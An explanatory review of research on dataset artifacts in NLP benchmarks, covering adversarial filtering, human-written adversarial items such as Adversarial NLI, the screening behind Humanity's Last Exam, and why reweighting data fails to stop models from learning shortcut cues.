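Phang and colleagues also fine-tuned all 18 models on the full training sets and compared them on every filtered evaluation set. Besides the two NLI datasets, they used two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered all the models' scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MultiNLI items, but none scored above 45% on the items that remained after the strongest filter.

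At that level, the models' ranking became unstable. On the hardest filtered NLI sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the order. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but the exact order depended on which model produced the embeddings.

A model did particularly badly when the filter used embeddings from the same pretrained network. In this case, every model dropped several places in the ranking except the weakest, which were already at the bottom and did not rise. The filter had removed the items that were easy for that network and kept the hard ones. Other models had different strengths, so they lost less.

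RoBERTa's 62.6% on filtered SNLI is an example of such a self-test, because the filter used RoBERTa's own embeddings. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered with BERT embeddings instead, RoBERTa scored 71.4%, and with embeddings from an older, weaker model it scored 78.9%. Weaker filters therefore leave many items that a stronger model can answer, by shortcut or by skill. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it. Combining several models in the filter might spread the disadvantage more fairly, but it would take more compute and would still tend to keep disputed items.

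### Scoring twins together

AFLite scores each WinoGrande question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. About a third of the questions that remain have no twin, so cues in their options no longer cancel. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that such questions were easier. Their RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, scored 78.3% on the development set but 71.5% on the 568 questions whose twin was also in the set. It must therefore have scored about 84% on the rest.

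Elazar and colleagues propose group scoring, which scores a group of related items by its worst-answered member. A model earns a point for a pair of twins only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. They also tested the same model on sentences with parts removed. One version deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The table shows percentage accuracy.

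| Dataset | Sentence | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | complete | 89.71 | 79.41 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | candidates deleted | 60.72 | 40.35 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | pronoun part only | 64.88 | 33.88 |
| WinoGrande | complete | 71.49 | 58.45 |
| WinoGrande | candidates deleted | 53.07 | 31.05 |
| WinoGrande | pronoun part only | 53.11 | 22.34 |

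Damaged sentences helped the model much less in WinoGrande than in the original challenge. Elazar and colleagues think AFLite is probably the reason. But the crowdworkers had already rejected questions that word association could solve, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the filter without results for unfiltered WinoGrande questions. Some of the original problems may also have been in the web text used to pretrain RoBERTa.

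Group scoring does not detect every shortcut. The model still earns the point if a cue gives the right answer for both twins, as the match between "weak" and the easier wall might.

Elazar and colleagues also tested pretrained models without any fine-tuning. The models had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "because the trophy is too", and then again with "suitcase" in place of "trophy". On WinoGrande, the best score for getting both sentences in a pair right was 20.8%. They describe the models' performance as random and attribute most of the progress on such tests to training on similar questions. But random guessing would get both sentences right about 25% of the time, so a lower score suggests something else, such as a model preferring the same word in both sentences, which never earns a point for the pair.

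### What rising scores can show

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which dataset makers filter more aggressively and model developers respond with larger models. They list six datasets that used adversarial filtering or a similar method, and give an early and a later score for each.

| Dataset | Task | First models | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | choose an ending | 59% | 86% |
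| ReCoRD | fill a gap using a news article | 47% | 94% |
| DROP | answer questions that require counting or arithmetic | 47 F1 | 88 F1 |
| HellaSwag | choose an ending | 47% | 93% |
| αNLI | choose the likelier explanation | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | resolve a pronoun | 79% | 90% |

F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. Models reached the higher scores within a year or two, and often did better than people. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that larger models find subtler correlations that the filters missed. They argue that if benchmark makers kept filtering with ever stronger models, the remaining items would eventually contain nothing a model could learn from.

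The scores alone do not show that later models relied on shortcuts. An adversarial filter keeps items that a particular model gets wrong, so a later model can improve by finding cues that the first one missed or by being better at the task. Some of the increase on WinoGrande may also have occurred because the filter used embeddings from RoBERTa, which set the first score of 79%, and did not target T5, which scored 90%.

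Partial-input baselines would help decide between the two explanations. If a later model gained mainly from cues in one part of the items, its score on that part alone should also have risen. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored at or near chance when given only the words around the pronoun, so cues in those words explain little of its 79% score. Cues that require the whole sentence could still have contributed, and these tests do not cover T5.

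*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examines whether HellaSwag, which developers still use to report scores for new models, is a valid test of common sense. One concern is nonsensical text, which does the most damage in the context or the right ending. Another is that HellaSwag assumes exactly one ending is correct. Adversarial filtering puts that assumption at risk, because a generated ending that no classifier can reject may also be correct. Finally, a model may be able to choose the right ending from its grammar or plausibility without reading the context. If a model scored highly from the endings alone, much of the rise from 47% to 93% could have come without any improvement in relating an ending to its context.

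## Having people write items that a model gets wrong

Unlike filtering, which can only choose among existing items, adversarial data collection has people write new ones while a model answers them. The writers look for items that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. This indirectly weakens cues by encouraging writers to produce items that go against them. If a model has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction, it will get another contradiction containing "nobody" right, but it might get an entailment containing the word wrong.

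### The loop behind Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method to collect a dataset of about 169,000 items in three rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis that should have that label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it assigns to each label.
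3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If it is wrong, the worker explains what might have misled it.
4. Two other people check the label of each item that fooled the model. If they do not both agree with the writer, a third person breaks the tie. The researchers discard items that remain in dispute.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and existing data, and use it in the next round.

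The development and test sets contain only verified items that the model got wrong. The training set also includes unverified items that the model labelled correctly.

The model in round 1 was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Rounds 2 and 3 used a group of RoBERTa models also trained on FEVER and the earlier rounds. The system picked one at random each time, so workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The share of hypotheses that the model misclassified and that passed verification fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, and was 8.6% in round 3, which also used more varied passages.

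The table shows percentage accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing scores 33%. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the three adversarial rounds. XLNet is another pretrained network of the time.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT | all | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
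| RoBERTa | all | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | all | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

BERT scored zero on the round 1 test set because the set consists of its errors. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same data, got nearly half of these items right. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet by six points on the items written against BERT but scored lower than XLNet on the two rounds written against RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found the same disadvantage for a model whose own embeddings were used to filter the test set.

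### Old cues and new ones

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. The table compares these partial-input baselines with a model that received both sentences.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI | hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial NLI | hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| Adversarial NLI | both sentences | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |

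The cues that predict labels in SNLI and MultiNLI were useless in Adversarial NLI, as one would expect if the writers had to produce items that fooled models already trained on those cues. But a model trained only on the new hypotheses scored 8 to 18 points above chance, so the new data contained other cues. In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premise barely improved the score. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gain to very difficult test items rather than poor training data, because RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI still scored about 86% on MultiNLI.

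Some of the new cues may be the habits of individual writers. The test set includes items from workers who contributed nothing to the training data. When RoBERTa had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 31.4% on these items and 31.1% on the whole test set. After training on all the data, it scored 49.7% on these items and 53.7% on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but BERT and XLNet show gaps of three to five points in the same direction. The unseen workers' items may also be spread differently over the rounds, which could explain part of the gap.

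*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six surface features, such as negation and length, separate the labels in 14 benchmarks. Adversarial NLI was among the benchmarks where they did so least well, with a lower AUC than SNLI (0.591) or MultiNLI (0.641).

### What the writers wrote about

An expert linguist labelled 500 development items from each round by the kind of reasoning they require. An item could have several labels.

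| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Pronouns and names | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Negation, comparison, cause and similar | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Word meanings | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Wordplay, reordering, writer's intentions | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Outside knowledge or additional facts | 53% | 59% | 63% |

The paper's text gives 17% rather than 10% for numbers in round 3, but either figure is a large drop. By then the models had trained on thousands of items about numbers, so such items probably fooled them less often. The new kinds of passage may also have contained fewer dates. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later hand-coded all 3,200 items in the three development sets with a finer scheme, to find which kinds of inference were most common and which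 were hardest for models.

The writers' choices also affected what models learned. Adding the three rounds of Adversarial NLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on a separate stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its accuracy barely changed on stress tests for two of the best-known shortcuts in NLI, negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%).

### Varying the strength of the model

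In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) examined how the choice of model affects the data. They used the reading comprehension format of SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of words in a passage. A worker wrote a question, highlighted the answer, and kept trying until the overlap between the model's answer and their own was 40 F1 or lower. The researchers ran the procedure with BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each.

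| Model in the loop | Model's F1 on SQuAD | Questions that beat it | Human F1 on the resulting test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 73.7 |

When workers wrote questions to fool stronger models, the questions were harder for people too. The questions also shared shorter runs of words with their passages than SQuAD's do, an average of 2.0 to 2.2 words compared with 3.0. Matching a question's wording to the passage is a common shortcut in this task, so workers had to write questions that couldn't be answered that way.

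Questions written against a weak model were still useful for training a stronger one. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions that it could not answer after training on SQuAD. It reached 39.9 F1 after training on questions written against BiDAF, the weaker model, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. However, models trained on these questions did worse on ordinary questions as the model used to collect them became stronger. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of writing questions against a model, because different workers wrote SQuAD's questions at a different time.

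### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that difficulty by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. The 741 people who wrote questions worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. All groups had nearly identical instructions and the same base pay, and were asked to write five questions per passage. The adversarial groups also saw the model's answers and earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled it, which could double their pay.

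The researchers also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. If, for example, two of a passage's five adversarial questions had fooled BERT, they put those two in a "fooled" training set. They put two of the five, chosen at random, in a "random" set, and two from the group without a model in a "standard" set. Each set therefore had the same number of questions about each passage, and 11,300 in total.

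They fine-tuned each of three models ten times on each set, then tested them on the adversarial data of Bartolo and colleagues and on 12 other question-answering datasets. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The last row is a simple average.

| Test | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
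| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| All 12 other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Adversarial training data helped on adversarial tests and usually hurt elsewhere. However, ELECTRA gained nothing on adversarial tests from questions written against ELECTRA. Among the 12 other datasets, the main exception was DROP, whose makers had also required workers to beat a model. For BERT, standard data was significantly better on nine of the 12, often by more than ten points. The gap between adversarial and standard data narrowed when the researchers added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones. RoBERTa then averaged 47.0% on the 12 datasets with the random set and 47.7% with the standard set.

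Questions that had fooled the model made worse training data than a random selection of questions from the same workers. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding. Wrong reference answers may also have contributed to the result, because they make a question especially likely to count as having fooled the model, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

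Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from the procedure or from chance. The evaluation sets had 1,130 questions each. In the standard set, 148 questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 in the fooled set. Workers apparently noticed that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, and moved to other subjects. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 18 in the random set required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 in the standard set. DROP requires a lot of numerical reasoning, which may explain why adversarial data helped on that benchmark.

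### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that such skews would even out if collection continued for longer. Once a model has learned to handle numbers, writers have to find another weakness, and after enough rounds the data might cover most of the task. To make many rounds practical, they limited the NLI task to two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and to ten paragraphs from old books.

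The researchers ran 20 rounds with three separate groups of workers. One group had no model, one worked against a fixed RoBERTa, and one worked against a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and about 7,000 of its 11,000 passed verification. For testing, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same paragraphs without a model, and 979 remained after crowdworkers checked them.

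For the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the data written against the retrained model gave the best results, with an accuracy of 84.4%. That was 26% fewer errors than with the data written without a model, which implies that the latter gave an accuracy of about 79%. The data written against the fixed model came in between. People scored 93.2%. Another network, ALBERT, showed the same order but smaller differences, with 85.8% for the retrained model's data, 84.6% for the fixed model's and 83.1% for the data written without a model. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much as an item written without a model.

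These findings are more consistent with those of Kaushik and colleagues than the headline results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and standard data was also better in the early rounds here. They also trained on thousands of passages and tested mostly on other datasets, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested on new statements about the ten paragraphs used in training. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and MultiNLI, the models from all three groups did about as well as one another and as the model they had started from. The gain from many rounds therefore appeared only on passages used in training. By the end there were about 700 training items per paragraph, and the same density for 10,000 passages would take seven million items. Fewer might be enough if what a model learns from one passage carries over to others, but there was no sign of that on HANS or MultiNLI.

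The adversarial data also had somewhat weaker cues. A hypothesis-only model scored 75.4% on the data written without a model and 69.7% on the data collected with the retrained model. The score fell partly because the labels were more evenly split in the adversarial data. The hypothesis-only model's advantage over always choosing the more common label fell only from about 17 points to 15. Because there were so many items about each paragraph, it may also have learned facts from paragraphs it never saw, so these scores probably overstate the cues in the wording.

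### Does a model's error make a good test item?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that ordinary benchmarks are full of artifacts but reject the remedy of collecting items that current models get wrong, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test.

They argue in part that a reading comprehension test should cover everything the task requires, including what the model in the loop already does well. If the makers keep only the questions that model gets wrong, the test no longer covers those skills, and a later model could lose them with no effect on its score. The shift away from "who" and "when" questions is a mild example of this, even though the random set kept questions that the model had answered correctly.

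They also object to the incentives that such a test creates. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a task's items correctly and their errors are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better at the task. A developer could therefore rise in the ranking by building a model that makes different errors rather than fewer. RoBERTa's 47.6% on the items that BERT got wrong probably reflects both greater skill and different errors, and the score does not show how much is due to each.

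Supporters of the method answer that the test should keep changing. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced an open platform where people write items against the best current models over many rounds, on the hypothesis that this will bring faster progress than fixed datasets. Nie and colleagues had already argued that if a benchmark becomes too easy, its makers can collect another round, and that people can write items against a more varied group of models. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, added a service that runs submitted models directly, lets people try them out, and measures robustness, speed and memory use as well as accuracy. Responding to the worry that adversarial writing narrows the data, Wallace and colleagues report that their adversarial items used more distinct words and word pairs than the others and were less similar to one another.

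New rounds and mixed groups of models make it harder for a system to score well just because it differs from one particular model, but they do not restore the items that every model in the loop gets right. The evidence on diversity does not settle whether this leaves gaps in coverage, because Wallace and colleagues kept items whether or not they had fooled the model, and a test set with a varied vocabulary can still miss some skills. The coverage objection therefore applies most strongly to test sets made only of errors, like those of Adversarial NLI. Bowman and Dahl do see a use for adversarial competitions, run alongside an ordinary benchmark, that compare how hard it is to find errors in each of several systems.

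### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) applied a similar screen, rejecting submitted questions that leading language models could answer. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the benchmark has 2,500 questions from experts in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the text-only questions are multiple-choice and the rest require a short exact answer.

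Like automatic filtering, this kind of screen tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer that no model gives, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The screen then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Stronger models make the problem worse. If they correctly answered 90% of the sound questions, the faulty share would rise to 34%. The makers have to rely on expert reviewers to find the errors.

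In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit concluding that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 70% on them.

Initial scores were low partly because of the screen, as with BERT's zero in the first round of Adversarial NLI. *ReThinker* reports scores below 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 and about 25.4% for Grok-4, a model from 2025. Later models may score higher, but some of the rise could come from making different errors from the models used in the screen, so it would not measure progress in expert knowledge alone.

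## Why models still learn shortcuts from balanced data

A dataset can have perfect single-word balance and still teach a model a shortcut, because words also predict labels in combination. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with a sentiment dataset of four two-word reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

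Each of the four words appears once under each label, so no word predicts the label on its own. A model could score 100% on these reviews either by learning how "very" and "not" affect the word that follows or by memorising the four word pairs. The two models would differ on new reviews. The one that memorised pairs would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and would have to guess the label of "good", which contains no pair.

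Balancing the pairs as well would remove the shortcut, but it can also remove the information a model needs to do the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | XOR output | Output of the added item |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four items, neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each pair again with the opposite output. Each pair then appears with outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so a model can learn nothing from the data.

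If balancing goes far enough in any dataset, even a perfect reader could only guess the labels. If the longest text has n words, every complete text is a combination of at most n words. Balancing all combinations of up to n words therefore gives each complete text every label equally often.

A useful level of balancing can still exist in between, as in the original XOR table, where single inputs don't predict the output and the only pattern left is the function itself. Language has no such fixed level, because the label of one review may depend on a single word and that of another on three. Adding "not very good" as a negative review to balance "very good" makes a group of three words predictive. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether language data can be free of spurious correlations and still contain enough to learn from, and whether a balancing algorithm could find that point. They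 also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano and colleagues studied the effect of reweighting real datasets to bring them closer to single-word balance. Besides SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI, they used Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

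They tried to balance nearly every word that occurs at least 100 times in a dataset. If each item has a weight, and the weights add up to 1, the condition for a word w and a label y is

(weight of items with w and label y) / (weight of all items with w) = 1 / (number of labels).

SNLI has 3,866 such words and three labels, which gives 11,598 conditions. An item counts towards the conditions of every word it contains, so a weight that helps to balance one word can unbalance another. Serrano and colleagues therefore searched for the weights that minimized the sum of the squared departures from these conditions. During training, they multiplied each item's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by the item's weight and by the number of items, so an item of average weight counted as much as it would without weighting.

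The table shows the average imbalance before and after reweighting. Imbalance is the distance between a label's share of the items that contain a given word and its share of the whole dataset. For word pairs, the researchers measured a random sample of 200 adjacent pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
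| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | not measured | not measured |

Single-word imbalance fell by about 70% on QNLI and QQP but by only 30% on SNLI, and it rose on MultiNLI. Serrano and colleagues attribute the rise to MultiNLI's low initial imbalance, and they left that dataset out of the later experiments. Equal weights, which would have left the imbalance unchanged, were among the possible solutions, so the search may have reduced a few large imbalances while increasing many small ones, or it may have stopped at a poor solution.

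Word pairs became less balanced on all three remaining datasets, and on SNLI their imbalance doubled. Some of this increase may come from rare pairs. A pair that occurs in three items, one under each label, is balanced when the items have equal weight, but almost any other weights will unbalance it. A model trained on the weighted data can still learn from these imbalances, whatever their cause.

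### Comparing usual and unusual labels

To test whether the models were biased, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in the original training data, leaving out common function words. For SNLI, they included "sleeping" for contradiction, "outdoors" for entailment and "favorite" for neutral. The researchers then formed two groups of test items:

- The usual-label group contains items in which one of these words appears with its associated label.
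- The unusual-label group contains items in which one of these words appears with a different label.

An item can belong to both groups if it contains two of the words. A model that has not learned the association between words and labels should be about equally accurate on both groups, while a biased model should be more accurate on the usual-label group.

Serrano and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They considered every way of distributing the model's correct answers among the same items. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the usual-label group has at least as many correct answers as it had in the model's actual results.

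Suppose six of ten items have the usual label and the other four have an unusual one. The model gets all six usual-label items right and one of the other four. There are 120 ways to distribute seven correct answers among ten items, and in four of them all six usual-label items are correct. The p-value is 4/120, or about 0.03.

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias. If the groups had 600 and 400 items and each group's accuracy stayed the same, the p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶⁰, but the accuracy gap would be no larger. The test also does not explain why a model does worse on the unusual-label items, which may be harder or more often mislabelled.

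### Results after reweighting

Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa three times on each version of each dataset. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, once on each version. The LSTMs started from scratch, so any bias they showed could not have come from pretraining on other text. The table shows the p-values. For RoBERTa, it gives the lowest and highest of the three runs.

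| Model | Dataset | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa | QNLI | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM | SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM | QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM | QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

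Reweighting weakened the evidence of bias in most cases, but the evidence remained very strong for both the LSTMs and RoBERTa on SNLI and QQP. It became stronger for the LSTM on QQP, although Serrano and colleagues say the LSTMs' p-values rose, which would mean weaker evidence. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary validation items changed by only about a point.

The fine-tuned QNLI models showed no evidence of bias after reweighting, but the evidence had been weak beforehand. The LSTM's bias on the same dataset was clear both before and after reweighting. RoBERTa may have relied less on individual words because pretraining had given it better ways to do the task, whereas the LSTM learned only from the training items.

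One explanation Serrano and colleagues offer is that the models learned the old associations through word pairs, which the new weights had not balanced. The evidence for this is indirect, because the pair measurements show how large the imbalances are but not whether they favour the same labels as the original single words. Pairs also became less balanced on QNLI, yet RoBERTa showed no evidence of bias there afterwards. On SNLI, more than two-thirds of the single-word imbalance remained, which may explain some of the bias.

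Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. Their experiments support this for weights chosen to balance single words. They did not try balancing words and word pairs together, which they doubt is feasible, or adding new items.

### A few items counted many times

Reweighting does not give a model more examples of a rare combination. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" appears in 2,368 items labeled contradiction and 13 items with other labels. Balancing the word across the three labels would mean giving those 13 items twice the total weight of the 2,368 contradictions, so each would count, on average, as much as 364 contradictions.

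The model would still train on thousands of different contradictions containing "nobody" and only a handful of exceptions. It could fit the exceptions by memorising something peculiar to each, such as an unusual name, and learn little about how the word affects an inference. Serrano and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety makes models generalise less well to new items with unusual labels, even when the two groups have about equal total weight.

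The rare items may also be of lower quality. Photo captions seldom reveal what anyone likes best, so an SNLI hypothesis containing "favorite" is usually neutral. When such a hypothesis has another label, the writer may have done something odd or made a mistake. Reweighting then increases the influence of any flawed items along with the sound ones.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Importance weights can matter less as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks in which one label counted up to 256 times as much as the other. They trained some networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning.

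Early in training, the weights changed how often a network chose each label, but this effect largely disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights also agreed on individual cat and dog photographs about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

To see why this can happen, consider a classifier with two labels. An item's margin is the classifier's score counted in the direction of the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. A common choice for the loss is

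log(1 + e^(−margin)),

which is close to e^(−margin) when the margin is large. Multiplying the loss by 256 is then the same as subtracting about 5.5 from the margin, because the natural logarithm of 256 is about 5.5. This makes a big difference when margins are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds. Once a model labels every training item correctly, it can go on reducing the loss by scaling up its scores, which increases all the margins together.

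Earlier theoretical work showed that when a linear model can separate the data perfectly, this process moves it toward the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for coefficients of a given overall size. This solution depends on which items are in the data, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how weights affect deep networks during training.

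Byrd and Lipton partly restored the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and so keeps the margins from growing without limit. But the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, and that strength can't be worked out from the weights. Deleting items instead of weighting them clearly changed the networks' predictions.

The fading effect of the weights probably explains only part of the bias that remained in Serrano and colleagues' RoBERTa models. With the most extreme weights, Byrd and Lipton's BERT needed more than 100 passes through the training data before its predictions settled, compared with three or four in ordinary fine-tuning. Serrano and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 15 passes, so the weights probably still had some influence, as the weaker evidence of bias also suggests. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole labels, not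 items that go against a cue.

### Why a reliable feature may not be enough

A model can keep using a cue even when another feature always gives the right answer. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial items with 300 features. One feature always matched the label, a cue matched it about 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. The cue's values were ten times as large as those of the reliable feature.

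The model labelled every training item correctly. On new items, it scored about 90% when the cue agreed with the label and about 30% when the cue disagreed. It had used the cue to label most of the training items and had used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

A simplified version of these data shows why that solution can win. Suppose there are 1,000 training items, 990 of them cue-aligned and 10 cue-conflicting. Each item has three features:

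- a reliable feature, which is 1 for positive items and −1 for negative ones
- a cue, which is 10 or −10 and has the same sign as the reliable feature on cue-aligned items only
- a feature that no other item has, such as a rare name, with a value of 10

The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The max-margin solution is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training item a margin of at least 1.

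Using only the reliable feature requires a coefficient of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The cue needs a coefficient of only 0.1 to give the 990 cue-aligned items a margin of 1, which adds 0.01 to the sum. The 10 cue-conflicting items then have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its own unique feature to reach a margin of 1. This takes ten coefficients of 0.2, which add 0.4. The sum of squares for the cue plus memorisation is therefore 0.41, less than the 1 for the reliable feature alone.

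The best solution mixes the two strategies. The table shows how much the reliable feature and the cue contribute to the margin of a new cue-aligned item. On a new cue-conflicting item, the cue lowers the margin by the same amount, and the model answers wrongly if the margin is negative. The unique features of new items contribute nothing because they did not appear in training.

| Training data | Reliable feature | Cue | Margin of a new cue-conflicting item |
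|---|---|---|---|
| 990 aligned, 10 conflicting | 0.29 | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| the same, with each conflicting item counted 99 times | 0.29 | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| 10 aligned, 10 conflicting | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 990 aligned, 990 different conflicting items | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

Counting each conflicting item 99 times balances the cue but doesn't change the solution, because repeating an item only repeats the requirement that its margin be at least 1. Deleting 980 aligned items removes the cue, but with only 20 items left, the model gets most of each training margin from the unique features. Puli and colleagues note that deletion can reduce reliance on the shortcut but makes models more prone to memorising the smaller dataset. Adding 980 different conflicting items works best in this example, because memorising so many exceptions would take larger coefficients than learning the reliable feature.

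The result depends on the cue having large values. If its values were only as large as the reliable feature's, using the cue would require an equally large coefficient, plus extra weight to handle the exceptions. In language, a word such as "nobody" may be similarly prominent to a network, while the relation between two sentences is harder to extract. The theory does not establish this comparison. It also assumes a feature that is always right, and disputed or mislabelled NLI items have no such feature.

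*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reports a similar effect in records of people's habits and measurements. The task was to predict which of two groups of obesity levels a person belonged to. A max-margin classifier trained on the original records made no errors on the test set and relied very little on whether people took public transport.

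The researchers then selected training records so that public transport became a cue, which agreed with the label in 581 records and conflicted with it in 10. The new classifier scored 99.5% on test records where the cue agreed with the label and 57.2% where it did not. The other features remained in the data and could still have separated the two groups.

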